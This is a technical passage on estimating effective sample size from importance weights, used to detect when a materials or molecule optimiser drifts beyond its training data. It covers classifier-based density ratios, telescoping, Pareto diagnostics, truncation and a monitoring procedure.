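With only samples, the laboratory can train a classifier to tell old records from new proposals. Suppose it has n records and m proposals, mixes them together, and trains the classifier to output c(x), the probability that x is a proposal. By Bayes' rule, the correct output is

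c(x) = m·q(x) / [m·q(x) + n·p(x)].

The odds, c/(1 − c), are then m·q(x) / [n·p(x)], and rearranging gives the weight:

w(x) = (n/m) · c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

With 10,000 records and 1,000 proposals, an output of 50% at x means a weight of 10. Records and proposals are then equally common near x, even though records outnumber proposals ten to one overall, so the optimiser must produce x ten times as often as the training distribution does.

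The formula needs a calibrated classifier, meaning that nine in ten of the inputs that receive an output of 0.9 should be proposals. High accuracy is not enough, because accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary an input falls. Moving an output from 0.99 to 0.999 changes no decision but raises the weight about tenfold. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) similarly note in their survey, *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, that a network's score can separate two samples well and still need calibration checks before anyone treats it as a ratio. The laboratory can check calibration on data held out of the classifier's training by grouping inputs with similar outputs and counting the proposals in each group.

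A perfectly calibrated classifier can still overstate the ESS fraction. For example, a classifier that learned nothing and gave every input a probability equal to the overall share of proposals would be perfectly calibrated, but all its weights would be 1 and the ESS fraction would be 100%. More generally, a calibrated classifier gives each input the average true weight of all the training inputs with the same classifier output. This averaging can only reduce the variance of the weights, so a weak classifier makes the ESS fraction too high. The average weight is still 1, so checking it doesn't reveal the error. The remedy is to try stronger classifiers and see whether the estimate falls.

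Sugiyama and co-authors developed methods that fit the weight function directly. KLIEP does this by minimising a KL divergence, while LSIF and uLSIF use least squares. The least-squares version looks for a function v(x) with the smallest average squared distance from w(x) over the training distribution. The true weights are unknown, but expanding the square leaves

(average of v² over the records) − 2 × (average of v over the proposals) + a constant,

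which needs only the two samples. Where the optimiser has moved beyond the records, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues warn, the method still returns an answer, but the answer is extrapolation.

### When the samples barely overlap

Classifier-based weights fail when the distributions are too far apart. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that classifiers typically work well up to a KL divergence of about 20 nats and are often severely inaccurate above that. They call this the density-chasm problem.

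A classifier's weight estimates can be far off when the classification task is too easy. Suppose the true odds for some input are a billion to one, but the classifier estimates a thousand to one. Its logistic loss (the usual training penalty) on that input is only about 0.001, and even a perfect estimate couldn't lower it by more than that. Training therefore does little to correct the estimate, although the resulting weight is wrong by a factor of a million.

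Rhodes and colleagues show that a limited sample is enough to cause the failure. They estimated the ratio between two normal distributions, one with a standard deviation of one millionth and the other with a standard deviation of 1. The narrow one is rather like the output of an optimiser that has converged on a single design. Their classifier could represent the true ratio exactly, and they chose its only parameter by grid search. With 10,000 points from each distribution, the estimate was still far off. Exponentially larger samples reduced the error only linearly. The KL divergence in this example is 13.3 nats, so 20 nats is not a safe limit.

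An ESS fraction cannot exceed exp(−KL), which is about two in a billion at 20 nats, so its exact value hardly matters at that point. The danger is that the classifier's weights may give an estimate that is far too high. Suppose the two samples are equally large and the classifier gives every record a probability of 0.001 of being a proposal. Every weight is then about 0.001. Because the ESS doesn't depend on the weights' scale, the estimated fraction is 100%, and only the average weight shows that something is wrong.

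The classifier's decisions can still give a limit that needs no calibration. On held-out data, let b be the share of proposals that it labels as proposals, and a the share of records that it mislabels as proposals. Treating the two labels as two families of material, as in the first section, gives

ρ ≥ b²/a + (1 − b)²/(1 − a).

This is a lower limit because it ignores any variation in the weights within each label. If b is 99% and a is 1%, ρ is at least 98, so the ESS fraction is at most about 1%. If the classifier mislabels none of 1,000 held-out records, the laboratory can set a to 0.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. A classifier that separates the two sets almost perfectly is therefore good evidence of a low ESS fraction, even when the estimated weights are too inaccurate to use.

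Telescoping, the remedy of Rhodes and colleagues, replaces one easy classification task with several harder ones. It builds a chain of intermediate datasets by blending randomly paired points from the two samples. For continuous features it takes weighted sums of the two points, and for discrete ones it copies some features from one point and the rest from the other. A classifier then learns the ratio between each dataset and the next, and the product of these ratios is the overall ratio:

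q/p = (q/r₁) × (r₁/r₂) × … × (r_k/p).

On the one-dimensional problem, telescoping did better with 100 points than a single classifier did with 100,000. On normal distributions with 320 dimensions, it stayed accurate up to 80 nats.

Each classifier in the chain is trained on its own part of the path, but afterwards they all have to score the same input. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in their experiments, though they called for more analysis. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) raises the issue again, noting that the input may lie far from the data that some or even all of the classifiers were trained on. This is a concern for an ESS calculation because the old records are all at one end of the chain.

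Later methods have changed the chain or shortened the calculation. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) uses multinomial logistic regression, which handles several classes at once. Score-based methods turn the chain into a continuous path, learn how fast the log density changes along it, and add up the changes by numerical integration. They are often more accurate when the distributions are far apart, but they usually run a neural network many times for each input. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reduce this to a single run in *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation*. They report competitive accuracy on tabular data and up to 68 times less computing time than methods that need 75 runs. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) also removes the numerical integration. *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation*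 (2025) presents a separate method, based on projections, for data with many features.

It is harder to say how much these advances help with the ESS. Chen, Zhao and colleagues test their method on density estimation, KL divergence, mutual information and the detection of unusual images. The first three mostly test whether the log ratios are accurate on average. The ESS depends on squared weights, so a few large errors among the highest weights can ruin the estimate.

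A better estimator also cannot make up for a lack of overlap between the distributions. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) notes that its method may perform poorly when the distributions share little support, and suggests plotting histograms of the log ratios for the two samples. If the histograms do not overlap, the distributions do not either, and there is little reason to trust the estimates. This check takes almost no extra work with any estimator.

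Another approach is to take the density ratio of the search distribution to an equal mixture of the search and training distributions. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) shows that this ratio stays bounded where the ordinary one grows without bound. In terms of the weight w, it equals 2w/(1 + w), which never exceeds 2. An ESS fraction computed from this ratio over the mixture cannot fall below 50%, so it is more stable but cannot show how far a search has gone.

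### Two estimates of the second moment

Because the second moment ρ is an average over either distribution, the laboratory can estimate it from its n records or from m fresh proposals:

ρ ≈ (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)², with xᵢ from the records,

ρ ≈ (1/m) Σ w(yⱼ), with yⱼ from the optimiser.

The calculation from records needs no new samples. If the weights are known only up to a constant, the laboratory can still use this calculation by dividing by the squared average weight. For the calculation from proposals, the laboratory must be able to sample from the optimiser, and the weights must be on the correct scale. If the scale is unknown, the laboratory can divide the weights by their average over the records.

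Proposals give a steadier estimate of ρ than records do, often by a wide margin. For the normal distribution that slides by 2 standard deviations, half of ρ comes from inputs more than 4 standard deviations above the training mean. On average, 0.3 of 10,000 records lie that far out, compared with about 230 of 10,000 proposals. A typical set of 10,000 records therefore misses that half of ρ and overstates the ESS fraction. To reduce the standard error to a tenth of ρ, the laboratory would need about 890 million records but only 5,400 proposals.

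Another advantage of proposals is that the laboratory does not have to make or measure them. But their weights depend on the training density where there are few records, and a fitted density or a classifier is least reliable there. The advantage of using proposals is therefore clearest when both probabilities are known. When the weights are estimated, it makes sense to compute both versions and investigate if they disagree. Unlike the records, the proposals can also reveal a region that the training distribution misses altogether.

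### Why long answers have low ESS fractions

Small changes in each token's probability add up over an answer. Suppose each token's log-ratio is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the new copy typically makes a token about 5% more or less likely than the old copy does. The ESS fraction for a single token is exp(−0.05²), or 99.75%. Over 1,000 tokens the variances sum to 2.5, so the fraction for the whole answer is exp(−2.5), or about 8%. At 2,000 tokens it is 0.7%.

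Assuming that the log-ratios are independent is generous. If every pair in the 1,000-token answer had a correlation of 0.001, the variance of their sum would double, and the fraction would again be 0.7%.

Researchers use several ratios for sequences, and they give very different pictures of the same drift:

| Ratio | What it multiplies | ESS fraction in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Token | One token's ratio | 99.75% |
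| Cumulative, at token 500 | All ratios up to that token | 29% |
| Sequence | All 1,000 ratios | 8% |
| Geometric mean | All 1,000 ratios, then takes the 1,000th root | 99.9998% |

The token ratio leaves out the change in the probability of the text before that token. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the token ratio as biased with low variance, and the sequence ratio as unbiased with high variance. The paper proposes the cumulative ratio and shows that it is unbiased and has lower variance than the sequence ratio.

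*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the geometric mean to train language models. Without it, according to the paper, a few tokens could make the ratio fluctuate dramatically, and answers of different lengths would need different limits on their ratios. These are sensible reasons to use it in an update, but taking the root removes nearly all of the variation that the ESS is supposed to measure.

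A reward model scores whole answers, so the sequence ratio is the right one for judging whether its training data still cover what the language model writes. Dividing the negative logarithm of the ESS fraction by the number of tokens allows comparison between batches of different lengths. In the example, this gives 0.0025 per token at any length.

Software uses the name "chi2_seq" for two different quantities. Li defines it as the average squared sequence ratio minus 1, which is 11.2 in the example. Swift's *training inference mismatch*, a page in the documentation of another training library, uses the name for a version based on the geometric mean, which is −0.0025 in the example. This version can be negative because it is not a variance. Subtracting 1 from the average square gives a variance only when the average is 1, and geometric means do not average to 1.

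### What value counts as low?

The best-known threshold comes from particle filters, which track something that changes over time, such as the position of a ship, by carrying forward a set of weighted guesses. Each step multiplies the weights by new factors, and they become more unequal. By convention, many filters resample when the ESS falls below half the number of guesses. They draw a new set of guesses in proportion to the weights and make all the weights equal again. Resampling adds noise because it duplicates some guesses and discards others, so a filter should not do it at every step. A threshold of one half is a workable compromise between this noise and the error from unequal weights.

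That reasoning does not apply to an optimiser. An ESS fraction of 50% means that the weights have a variance of 1 and that standard errors are 41% larger than with equal weights, which is often tolerable. Shifting a normal distribution by only 0.83 standard deviations lowers the ESS fraction to 50%, and best-of-4 selection takes it below that. A laboratory that stopped at 50% would end most searches before they had achieved much. A laboratory also has no equivalent of resampling, since copying old records adds no information about new materials.

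Li's example plotting script marks an ESS fraction of 0.5 as "Good" and 0.3 as "Warning". These thresholds are illustrative and do not come from an analysis of when training fails. They also apply to truncated weights. With truncation at 2, the average squared weight is at most twice the average weight, so the ESS fraction is at least half the average weight and can fall below 0.3 only if the average truncated weight is below 0.6. In the 1,000-token example, truncation raises the ESS fraction from 8% to 44%, so the warning would not appear.

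An absolute count is easier to justify because the laboratory can work it out from what it needs. Suppose it wants to estimate the average error among the proposals with a standard error of 0.5 kelvin. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5 kelvin, it needs an ESS of (5/0.5)², or 100, provided the weights are only weakly related to the errors. For a refit, it can fit the same model to random subsets of 50, 100, 200 and more records and note the size at which the error on held-out data becomes acceptable. A linear model with ten coefficients will usually need far fewer records than a neural network. This count is approximate because the subsets are unweighted and come from the training distribution.

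If the laboratory does not refit, it can derive a lower limit on the ESS fraction from the error bound in the previous section, and this limit is as conservative as that bound. To guarantee a mean absolute error below T, the population ESS fraction has to be at least (root-mean-square error on held-out data / T)². With a root-mean-square error of 7 kelvin and a tolerance of 20 kelvin, the limit is 12%.

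A baseline measured before any drift also shows how much of the ESS fraction's shortfall from 100% comes from the measurement. Huang and colleagues found that the fraction can be below 100% even when a language model trains on text it has just written, partly because the generating and training programs compute different probabilities for the same text. They measure the fraction in one such training step, or average it over a few, and compare later values with it. A laboratory that uses a classifier can get a baseline by randomly splitting its old records in half and training the classifier to tell the halves apart. The true fraction is then 100%, so any shortfall is estimation error.

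Dividing the current effective-sample fraction by the baseline isolates the effect of drift exactly if measurement error and drift make independent, normally distributed contributions to the log weights, because the variances then add and the fractions multiply. With a baseline of 90% and a current value of 45%, drift alone would give a fraction of 50%. The laboratory still needs a minimum effective sample size or an error tolerance to decide how much drift to accept.

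### A monitoring procedure

The procedure below keeps the count and the fraction separate and uses untruncated weights throughout. `logsumexp` is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, computed after subtracting the largest term, as in the first case above.

```
BEFORE THE SEARCH
  min_count    = ESS needed for the average or the refit
  min_fraction = (held-out RMS error / largest acceptable error)^2
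  baseline     = "fraction" below, computed with no drift

IN EVERY ROUND
  # Log weights: a[i] for n old records, b[j] for m new proposals
  #   known or fitted densities:  log q(x) - log p(x)
  #   sequences:                  sum over all tokens except padding
  #   classifier, held-out data:  log(c / (1 - c)) + log(N_rec / N_prop)
  #                               N_rec, N_prop = its training-set sizes

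  mean_weight   = exp(logsumexp(a) - log(n))
  ess           = exp(2 * logsumexp(a) - logsumexp(2 * a))
  from_records  = ess / n
  from_search   = exp(log(m) - logsumexp(b))
  fraction      = min(from_records, from_search)

  if mean_weight is far from 1:
      check the density model or classifier, and look for missing regions
  if from_search is far below from_records:
      treat ess as too high; the records miss the largest weights
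  if n * fraction < min_count:
      do not refit or rely on reweighted averages
  if fraction / baseline < min_fraction:
      measure some of the new proposals before searching further
```

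## When do these measures mislead?

A high ESS fraction is falsely reassuring when the old records contain nothing from a region the optimiser has reached, or when the largest weights are too rare to appear in the sample. A low fraction can be a false alarm when the optimiser has only narrowed its search, or has moved in directions that do not affect the outcome.

### A region with no records

Suppose the training distribution is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The optimiser makes 90% of its proposals from this same distribution and 10% from a normal distribution of equal width centred on 10. The weight of an input x is then

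w(x) = 0.9 + 0.1 · exp(10x − 50).

Near the training data the second term is negligible. It is only 0.000005 at x = 4, and fewer than one training point in a million has a weight above 0.91. A laboratory with 10,000 records therefore finds that every weight is 0.9 and the ESS fraction is 100%. The population ESS fraction, however, is about 4 × 10⁻⁴², because ρ contains the term 0.01 · exp(100). The laboratory would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ records to expect even one above 8, where nearly all the distant proposals lie.

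If the predictor is off by 2 kelvin near the data and by 50 kelvin around 10, its average error over the proposals is 6.8 kelvin. The self-normalised estimate from the records is only 2 kelvin, even though the effective sample size looks excellent.

Two checks catch the problem. The first is the average weight, which is 0.9 instead of 1. As with family C earlier, the shortfall is the share of proposals that the records do not represent. A density fit that is too wide can cause the same shortfall, so a value of 0.9 is a reason to investigate, not proof that a region is missing. The check matters more when the optimiser uses the weighted records to choose its search distribution, because it may then favour distributions that place proposals in regions the records do not represent.

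The second check uses the optimiser's own proposals. About one in ten comes from the distant part and typically has a weight of around 5 × 10²⁰, so an ESS fraction estimated from proposals is effectively zero. The estimate varies by many powers of ten between batches because even the proposals miss the very largest weights, but the conclusion stays the same. With 50 proposals per batch, only about one batch in 200 would contain none from the distant part.

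Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) give an example in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. The training distribution picks one of N items with equal probability. The search distribution puts just over half its probability on the last item and spreads the rest evenly, so every other item has a weight of one half. With a million items and 1,000 records, the last item is almost certainly absent, in which case the observed weights are all equal and the ESS is 1,000. The only sign of the problem in the records is that the average weight is 0.5 instead of the expected 1.

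The same thing can happen in lattice physics, where models like those of Iso and Wang generate field configurations and the weights correct them towards the physical distribution. Suppose a magnet is equally likely to point up or down, and a model generates only the upward configurations, with the correct relative probabilities. Every configuration from the model has a weight of one half, so the ESS fraction is 100%. If the fraction were computed from a sample of the physical distribution instead, it would be zero, because the model never produces half of those configurations. Physicists usually know the physical probabilities only up to a constant, so they cannot check whether the weights average 1. They need configurations from another source, such as a slower conventional simulation, to detect that half are missing.

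Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, report a related failure in language models that train on text from an older copy of the model. A KL divergence measured on the older copy's text missed some training collapses. One likely reason is that a model can go wrong after openings that only the newer copy writes.

### Weights too rare to appear in the sample

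A sample can also understate the variance even when the training distribution covers every proposal. Suppose the training density decays exponentially at rate 3 and the search density at rate 1. The weight is exp(2x)/3, and its variance is infinite, so the population ESS fraction is zero. Any finite sample, however, gives a positive fraction. By a rough calculation, the sample fraction is typically about 40% with 100 records, 9% with 10,000 and 2% with a million. The 2017 preprint of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* uses these two distributions in an example where the observed variance grows greatly between 100 and 10,000 draws, and the average weight still makes big jumps at 100,000.

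A quick test is to compute the ESS fraction on random subsets of increasing size. If the fraction is still falling at the full sample size, its true value is probably lower than the full-sample estimate.

The difficulty remains even when the variance is finite. In an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, the training distribution is that of the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the search distribution is that of the number in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Each extra head multiplies the weight by 2.33, and ρ is 1.16¹⁰⁰, or about 2.8 million. About four in ten samples of 1,000 records contain no count above 65. The average weight in such a sample is about 0.16, although the true mean is 1, and the standard error calculated from the same weights is only about 0.06. Chatterjee and Diaconis ran the example up to a million draws, and the estimated standard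 deviation stayed fairly small throughout.

The ESS is a better guide here than the standard error to whether the estimate is reliable. In the same samples it is about 7, which is low enough to deter anyone from relying on the estimate, though still far above the population value of 0.0004 for 1,000 records.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that the estimated variance of a weighted average is generally an unreliable test of convergence. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every pair of distributions, at which the estimated variance will probably be below that tolerance. Convergence can take arbitrarily long, so the test must sometimes pass too early. The theorem matters more in principle than in practice, since its upper limit on that sample size is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect that self-normalised diagnostics, which include the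 ESS formula, may have the same flaw, but they have no proof.

Their other main result is the one behind the earlier rule of exp(KL) records. If n = exp(KL + t) for some positive t, the mean absolute error of the direct weighted estimate of a quantity f is at most

‖f‖ · [ exp(−t/4) + 2 · √P(ln w > KL + t/2) ],

where ‖f‖ is the root-mean-square of f over the proposals, and P is the share of proposals that meet the condition. The bound is small only if few proposals have log weights far above the average. In the other direction, with exp(KL − t) records the average weight will probably be well below 1, unless many proposals have log weights far below the average.

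For the two coins, the KL divergence is 8.2 nats and exp(KL) is about 3,700, far below the 2.8 million estimated from ρ. The log weights have a standard deviation of 3.9, so the threshold is uncertain by a factor of about 50 in either direction.

In the missing-region example, the log weights do not cluster. Nine in ten proposals have a log weight near −0.1, and the rest have one near 48. Their average, the KL divergence, is 4.7 nats, and exp(KL) is only 107, far below the number of records needed. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, prove an exact condition that does not require clustering. It implies that the average weight converges to 1 if and only if the weights of the optimiser's proposals become negligible compared with the number of records.

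This is a limit theorem, so it gives no cutoff for a particular sample, but it suggests comparing the proposals' weights with the number of records, n. For the two coins, 63% of proposals have a weight above 1,000, so 1,000 records are too few. In the missing-region example, a tenth of the proposals have weights around 5 × 10²⁰, which is far more than the number of records any laboratory could collect.

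### The Pareto shape diagnostic

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest replacing the variance with the largest weight's average share of the total, and accepting the sample if that share is below, say, 1%. In the coin example, a single record of 65 heads would have about a third of the total weight. But Chatterjee and Diaconis point out that this test also fails when the records don't include the one item that matters.

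Vehtari and co-authors use more of the largest weights. In the 2024 version of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, they fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the top of the sample. The procedure has three steps:

1. Take the largest weights, either a fifth of the sample or three times the square root of its size, whichever is smaller. For 10,000 records, that is 300 weights.
2. Fit the Pareto distribution to them. Its shape parameter k describes how slowly large weights become rare. When k is positive, the chance of a weight above t eventually falls in proportion to t^(−1/k).
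3. Warn the user if the estimated k exceeds 1 − 1/log₁₀(n) or 0.7, whichever is lower. The limit is 0.5 for 100 records, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 above about 2,000.

The variance is infinite from k = 0.5 onwards, and the mean from k = 1. The limit lies between these values because the error can still shrink at a useful rate when the variance is infinite. For k between 0.5 and 1, the error of a plain weighted average shrinks roughly like n^(k − 1). If both densities are exponential, with the search density decaying at rate 1 and the training density at rate θ, then k is 1 − 1/θ, which rises quickly as θ increases above 1.

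| Training decay rate θ | True k | Variance of the weights | Extra records needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | finite | 100 times as many |
| 3 | 0.67 | infinite | 1,000 times |
| 4 | 0.75 | infinite | 10,000 times |
| 10 | 0.90 | infinite | 10 billion times |

Vehtari and co-authors also smooth the weights by replacing the largest ones with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, and they cap every weight at the largest one observed. In their experiments, the smoothed estimates were reliable when the estimated k was below 0.7.

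The diagnostic also works for weights with a maximum too high for the sample to come near. The coin weights cannot exceed 1.4¹⁰⁰, but over the range that 1,000 records cover, they behave like weights with k above 1. In such cases the estimate describes the sampled range, and the tail may be quite different beyond it.

Missing regions are harder to detect. Adding a constant to every weight leaves the fitted shape unchanged, so in the normal example the fit depends only on the tiny amounts by which the weights exceed 0.9. These amounts grow by a factor of 22,000 per standard deviation, so a laboratory that knew both densities exactly would get a warning, but an error of one part in a million in the estimated weights would hide it. In the example with N items, all the observed weights are equal, so there is no tail to fit.

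### What the formula leaves out

Elvira and colleagues object to the ESS formula partly because its result can never fall below 1, even when the estimator has infinite variance and its true effective sample size is zero. The formula also uses only the records' weights and ignores where the records lie. If a laboratory copied every record in its database, the ESS would double with no new information. A thousand measurements of nearly identical compounds count as much as a thousand varied ones if the weights are the same.

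Whether an ESS is large enough depends on the quantity being averaged. When the training and search distributions are identical, every weight is 1 and the ESS equals the number of records. But suppose the laboratory wants to estimate how often a standard normal input falls more than 4 standard deviations from its mean. A sample of 10,000 records contains 0.6 such inputs on average, so about half of all samples contain none and give an estimate of zero.

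For some quantities, the true effective sample size has a simple form. If a normal distribution shifts by m standard deviations and the laboratory estimates the new mean, the true effective sample size in large samples is a fraction exp(−m²)/(1 + m²) of the actual sample size. The usual formula omits the denominator, so at a shift of 2 standard deviations it gives 1.8% instead of 0.4%. It overstates the true value by a factor of 1 + m², which increases with the shift, in agreement with simulations by Elvira and colleagues.

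The formula can also underestimate the ESS. Suppose the two distributions have the same mean, but the training distribution is twice as wide. The formula gives an ESS fraction of 66%, but the true figure for estimating the mean is 116%, so 100 old records estimate it as accurately as 116 new ones. This is because the wide sample contains more of the outlying inputs that most influence a mean. Elvira and colleagues use this kind of case to reject the common belief that a low ESS always means importance sampling has failed.

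One remedy is to multiply each weight by the absolute size of the quantity being averaged before computing the ESS. With the Pareto diagnostic, the user can similarly fit the shape parameter to the product of the weight and the quantity. Both options would suit a laboratory that cares about one particular average, such as the mean squared error over its proposals. Neither adds information about proposals that have no counterpart in the records.

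### Targeted effective sample size

Hofstede (2026) tries to correct the formula for studies of cause and effect in *Positivity Sized-Up Effectively*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Such studies often compare treated and untreated people using data in which treatment was not assigned at random. Researchers weight each person by one divided by the probability of the treatment that person received. They usually have to fit the model of this probability, called a propensity model, to the same data. The positivity assumption, which is the same as coverage, requires every kind of person to have some chance of each treatment.

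The usual ESS formula assumes that the outcome varies equally under the observed and the target distribution. Hofstede argues that this contradicts the reason for weighting, which is that the two distributions differ. His "targeted ESS" instead uses the variance ratio that Kong started from. It divides the estimated variance of a plain average in a randomised experiment by the variance of the weighted estimate, then multiplies by the number of people. Both variances use the outcomes as well as the weights.

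Hofstede tested the targeted ESS on simulated data with five background characteristics and 500 people, repeating each simulation 100 times. As he moved the treated and untreated groups apart, the targeted ESS at first fell, as it should. Beyond a separation of about 2, the version for unnormalised weights rose again, and beyond about 7 it reached 100%. By then the groups no longer overlapped, so each person's characteristics determined their treatment. The probability of the treatment each person received was therefore 1, and so was every weight.

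The average weight would also show this lack of overlap. To estimate what would happen if everyone received the treatment, researchers give untreated people a weight of zero and average over everyone. The average weight should be 1. If the treated and untreated groups are the same size and do not overlap, it is 0.5, because half the population has no treated counterpart.

The targeted ESS also failed to detect a wrong propensity model. Hofstede made the true probabilities depend on a squared term and an interaction between characteristics, then fitted a simple logistic regression that had neither. The targeted ESS barely changed as these terms grew stronger. When he shifted the estimated probabilities by a constant amount on the logit scale, the self-normalised version stayed about the same, while the unnormalised version fell towards zero. He recommends separate tests for coverage and for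 the propensity model, and sees the targeted ESS mainly as a way to communicate how much the weighting reduces precision.

### Narrowing the search

Suppose the training distribution is a standard normal, and the optimiser's search distribution has the same centre but has narrowed to a tenth of the width. The ESS fraction is √(0.01 × 1.99), or 14%, even though about 95% of the proposals lie within 0.2 of the centre, where nearly 1,600 of 10,000 training records also lie.

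Shifting the search by 1.4 standard deviations without changing its width leaves an effective sample size of 14% of the records, the same as narrowing it does, but the two changes affect a predictor quite differently. For a straight line fitted to n records with noise variance σ², the variance of the prediction at x is about σ²(1 + x²)/n, which averages 2σ²/n over the training distribution. Narrowing the search roughly halves this average to 1.01σ²/n, while shifting it roughly doubles the average to 3.96σ²/n.

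An ESS of 14% is less alarming as a count. With 10,000 records it is 1,400, which is enough to estimate most averages or refit a simple model. The weights also differ between the two searches, since none exceeds 10 in the narrowed search, while those in the shifted search have no upper limit. A laboratory can also compare the training density at each proposal with the densities at its old records. If the proposals mostly have higher densities, the optimiser has probably moved towards the middle of the data.

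That comparison becomes unreliable with many features. An optimiser that narrows its search to a tenth of the training standard deviation in each of ten independent features has an ESS fraction of 3 × 10⁻⁹. The centre of the training data has the highest density, but of 10,000 records, almost certainly none is within 0.2 standard deviations of it in every feature. The low ESS can be a false alarm for a linear model, which can still predict well there by combining information from records on all sides, but not for a method that copies the nearest measured material, because that material is far away.

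### Features that do not matter

An optimiser can also move a long way in features that have no effect on the outcome. If it shifts each of 20 independent features by half a standard deviation, the ESS fraction is exp(−20 × 0.25), or 0.7%. If the predictor does not use any of these features, the distribution of its predictions is unchanged. If the true outcome does not depend on them either, the distribution of prediction errors is also unchanged, and the drift is harmless.

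The laboratory can avoid the false alarm by computing weights only from the relevant features, comparing how often the search and training distributions produce each combination of them. The earlier result of Maia Polo and Vicente implies that leaving features out can never lower the population ESS fraction, and in the example the fraction rises from 0.7% to 100%. If the errors depend only on the relevant features, the weighted average is still correct and usually more precise.

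These measures can mislead when the predictor ignores features that affect the outcome. Suppose the true critical temperature rises by 1 kelvin for each standard deviation in each of 20 ignored features. In the training data, their combined effect has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4.5 kelvin, so it looks like ordinary noise. If the optimiser shifts all 20 by half a standard deviation, the predictions become 10 kelvin too low on average. Yet the weights computed on the features assumed to be relevant are all 1, and the ESS fraction is 100%.

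Importance weights can miss a shift in features they leave out, and choosing the features by looking inside the predictor makes this problem worse. The last hidden layer of a neural network, for example, may have discarded exactly the features that the predictor wrongly ignores. It can also be impossible to learn from the training data that a feature matters. If no measured material contains a certain element, we can't work out from the records what that element does, and leaving it out of the weights hides the fact that the data don't cover materials containing it.

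It is therefore safer to compute the ESS fraction twice, once with all features and once with only the relevant ones. If the first gives 0.7% and the second gives 100%, the fraction depends heavily on the choice of features. The laboratory can then measure a few proposals that are unusual in the excluded features. If the errors are no larger for these proposals, that is evidence that excluding the features was sound, at least in the directions tested.

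### Truncation

Truncation makes drift look smaller, as the earlier examples showed, and the effect grows as the optimiser moves further away. For a normal distribution that slides at constant width, truncating the weights at 2 has these effects in a large sample:

| Shift, in standard deviations | ESS fraction before truncation | ESS fraction after truncation | Average truncated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
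| 1 | 37% | 63% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 33% | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.012% | 14% | 0.19 |

At a shift of 3, truncating the weights makes the ESS fraction more than a thousand times as high. If the limit were low enough, all the weights would be equal and the fraction would be 100% at any shift.

Truncated weights correspond to a distribution proportional to p(x) · min(w(x), 2), which lies closer to the training data than the search distribution does. The ESS then measures the distance to this closer distribution instead of to the search distribution. The average truncated weight is more informative because it is the share of the search probability that truncation keeps. At a shift of 2, truncation removes 57% of the search probability.

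Truncation can still improve an estimate, because it lowers the variance while adding some bias. Ionides's rule limits each weight to √n times the average weight, or 100 times the average for 10,000 records. The limit rises with the sample size, so the bias eventually disappears. Vehtari and co-authors compare this rule with their own method, Pareto smoothing, which also changes the largest weights and so also distorts the ESS as a measure of drift.

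Resampling has an even stronger effect. Elvira and colleagues note that after resampling, the ESS of a particle filter equals the number of particles, even if they are all copies of the same one.

### A change in the rule itself

Weights depend only on the inputs, so they don't change when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. For example, a laboratory's new instrument might read 5 kelvin too high while the optimiser still proposes materials from the same distribution as the training data. Every weight would be 1 and the ESS fraction would be 100%, but the old predictor's estimates would be 5 kelvin below the new readings on average. A reward model has the same problem if the people whose judgements it predicts receive new instructions.

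Two laboratories with the same recorded compositions and the same proposals will compute the same weights, even if the instrument has changed in only one of them. No better formula for the weights can fix this, because detecting the change requires new outcomes.

The most direct test is to measure some of the old materials again. If each reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 2 kelvin, the difference between an old and a new reading has a standard deviation of 2.8 kelvin. The average difference over nine materials has a standard error of 0.9 kelvin, so a change of 5 kelvin would stand out. Drift in the search could not explain such a change, because the compositions are the same.

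## Do these measures warn of trouble when an algorithm designs materials or molecules?

These measures give some warning of trouble. In a laboratory experiment on virus proteins, a score based on importance weights rose along with the predictor's error as the search went on, and it identified failed designs better than disagreement among several predictors did. In simulated materials design, controlling the variance of the weights made retraining the predictor more useful. Neither experiment tested whether a low effective sample size is a good signal to stop a search.

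### Adaptive sampling

Most of the search algorithms in this section repeat the loop from the first section, in which the optimiser draws a batch of candidates, scores them with a fixed predictor and shifts towards the best. They shift by giving each candidate a selection weight that rises with its score and refitting the search distribution to the weighted candidates.

The effect of the selection weights compounds from round to round. Suppose the predictor rates candidate A as twice as likely to succeed as candidate B, and the loop uses that chance of success as the selection weight. Each round then doubles the odds of the search choosing A over B, so ten rounds multiply them by 1,024. If the predictor has overestimated A, that error compounds too, and nothing draws the search back towards the data.

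Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, change the selection weight to

(p(x) / q(x)) × (predicted chance that x succeeds).

The first factor is the reciprocal of the importance weight, with p(x) taken from a generative model fitted to the predictor's training inputs. If the search samples a region a thousand times as often as it occurs in the training distribution, a candidate from that region counts for a thousandth as much. The candidates came from q(x), so the q(x) terms cancel, and the target of each refit is the training distribution conditioned on success. The search then favours A over B by a factor of 2, no matter how many rounds it runs.

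The rounds are still necessary because successful candidates are usually too rare to appear in a batch drawn from the training distribution. The algorithm therefore starts with an easy threshold and raises it as the candidates improve.

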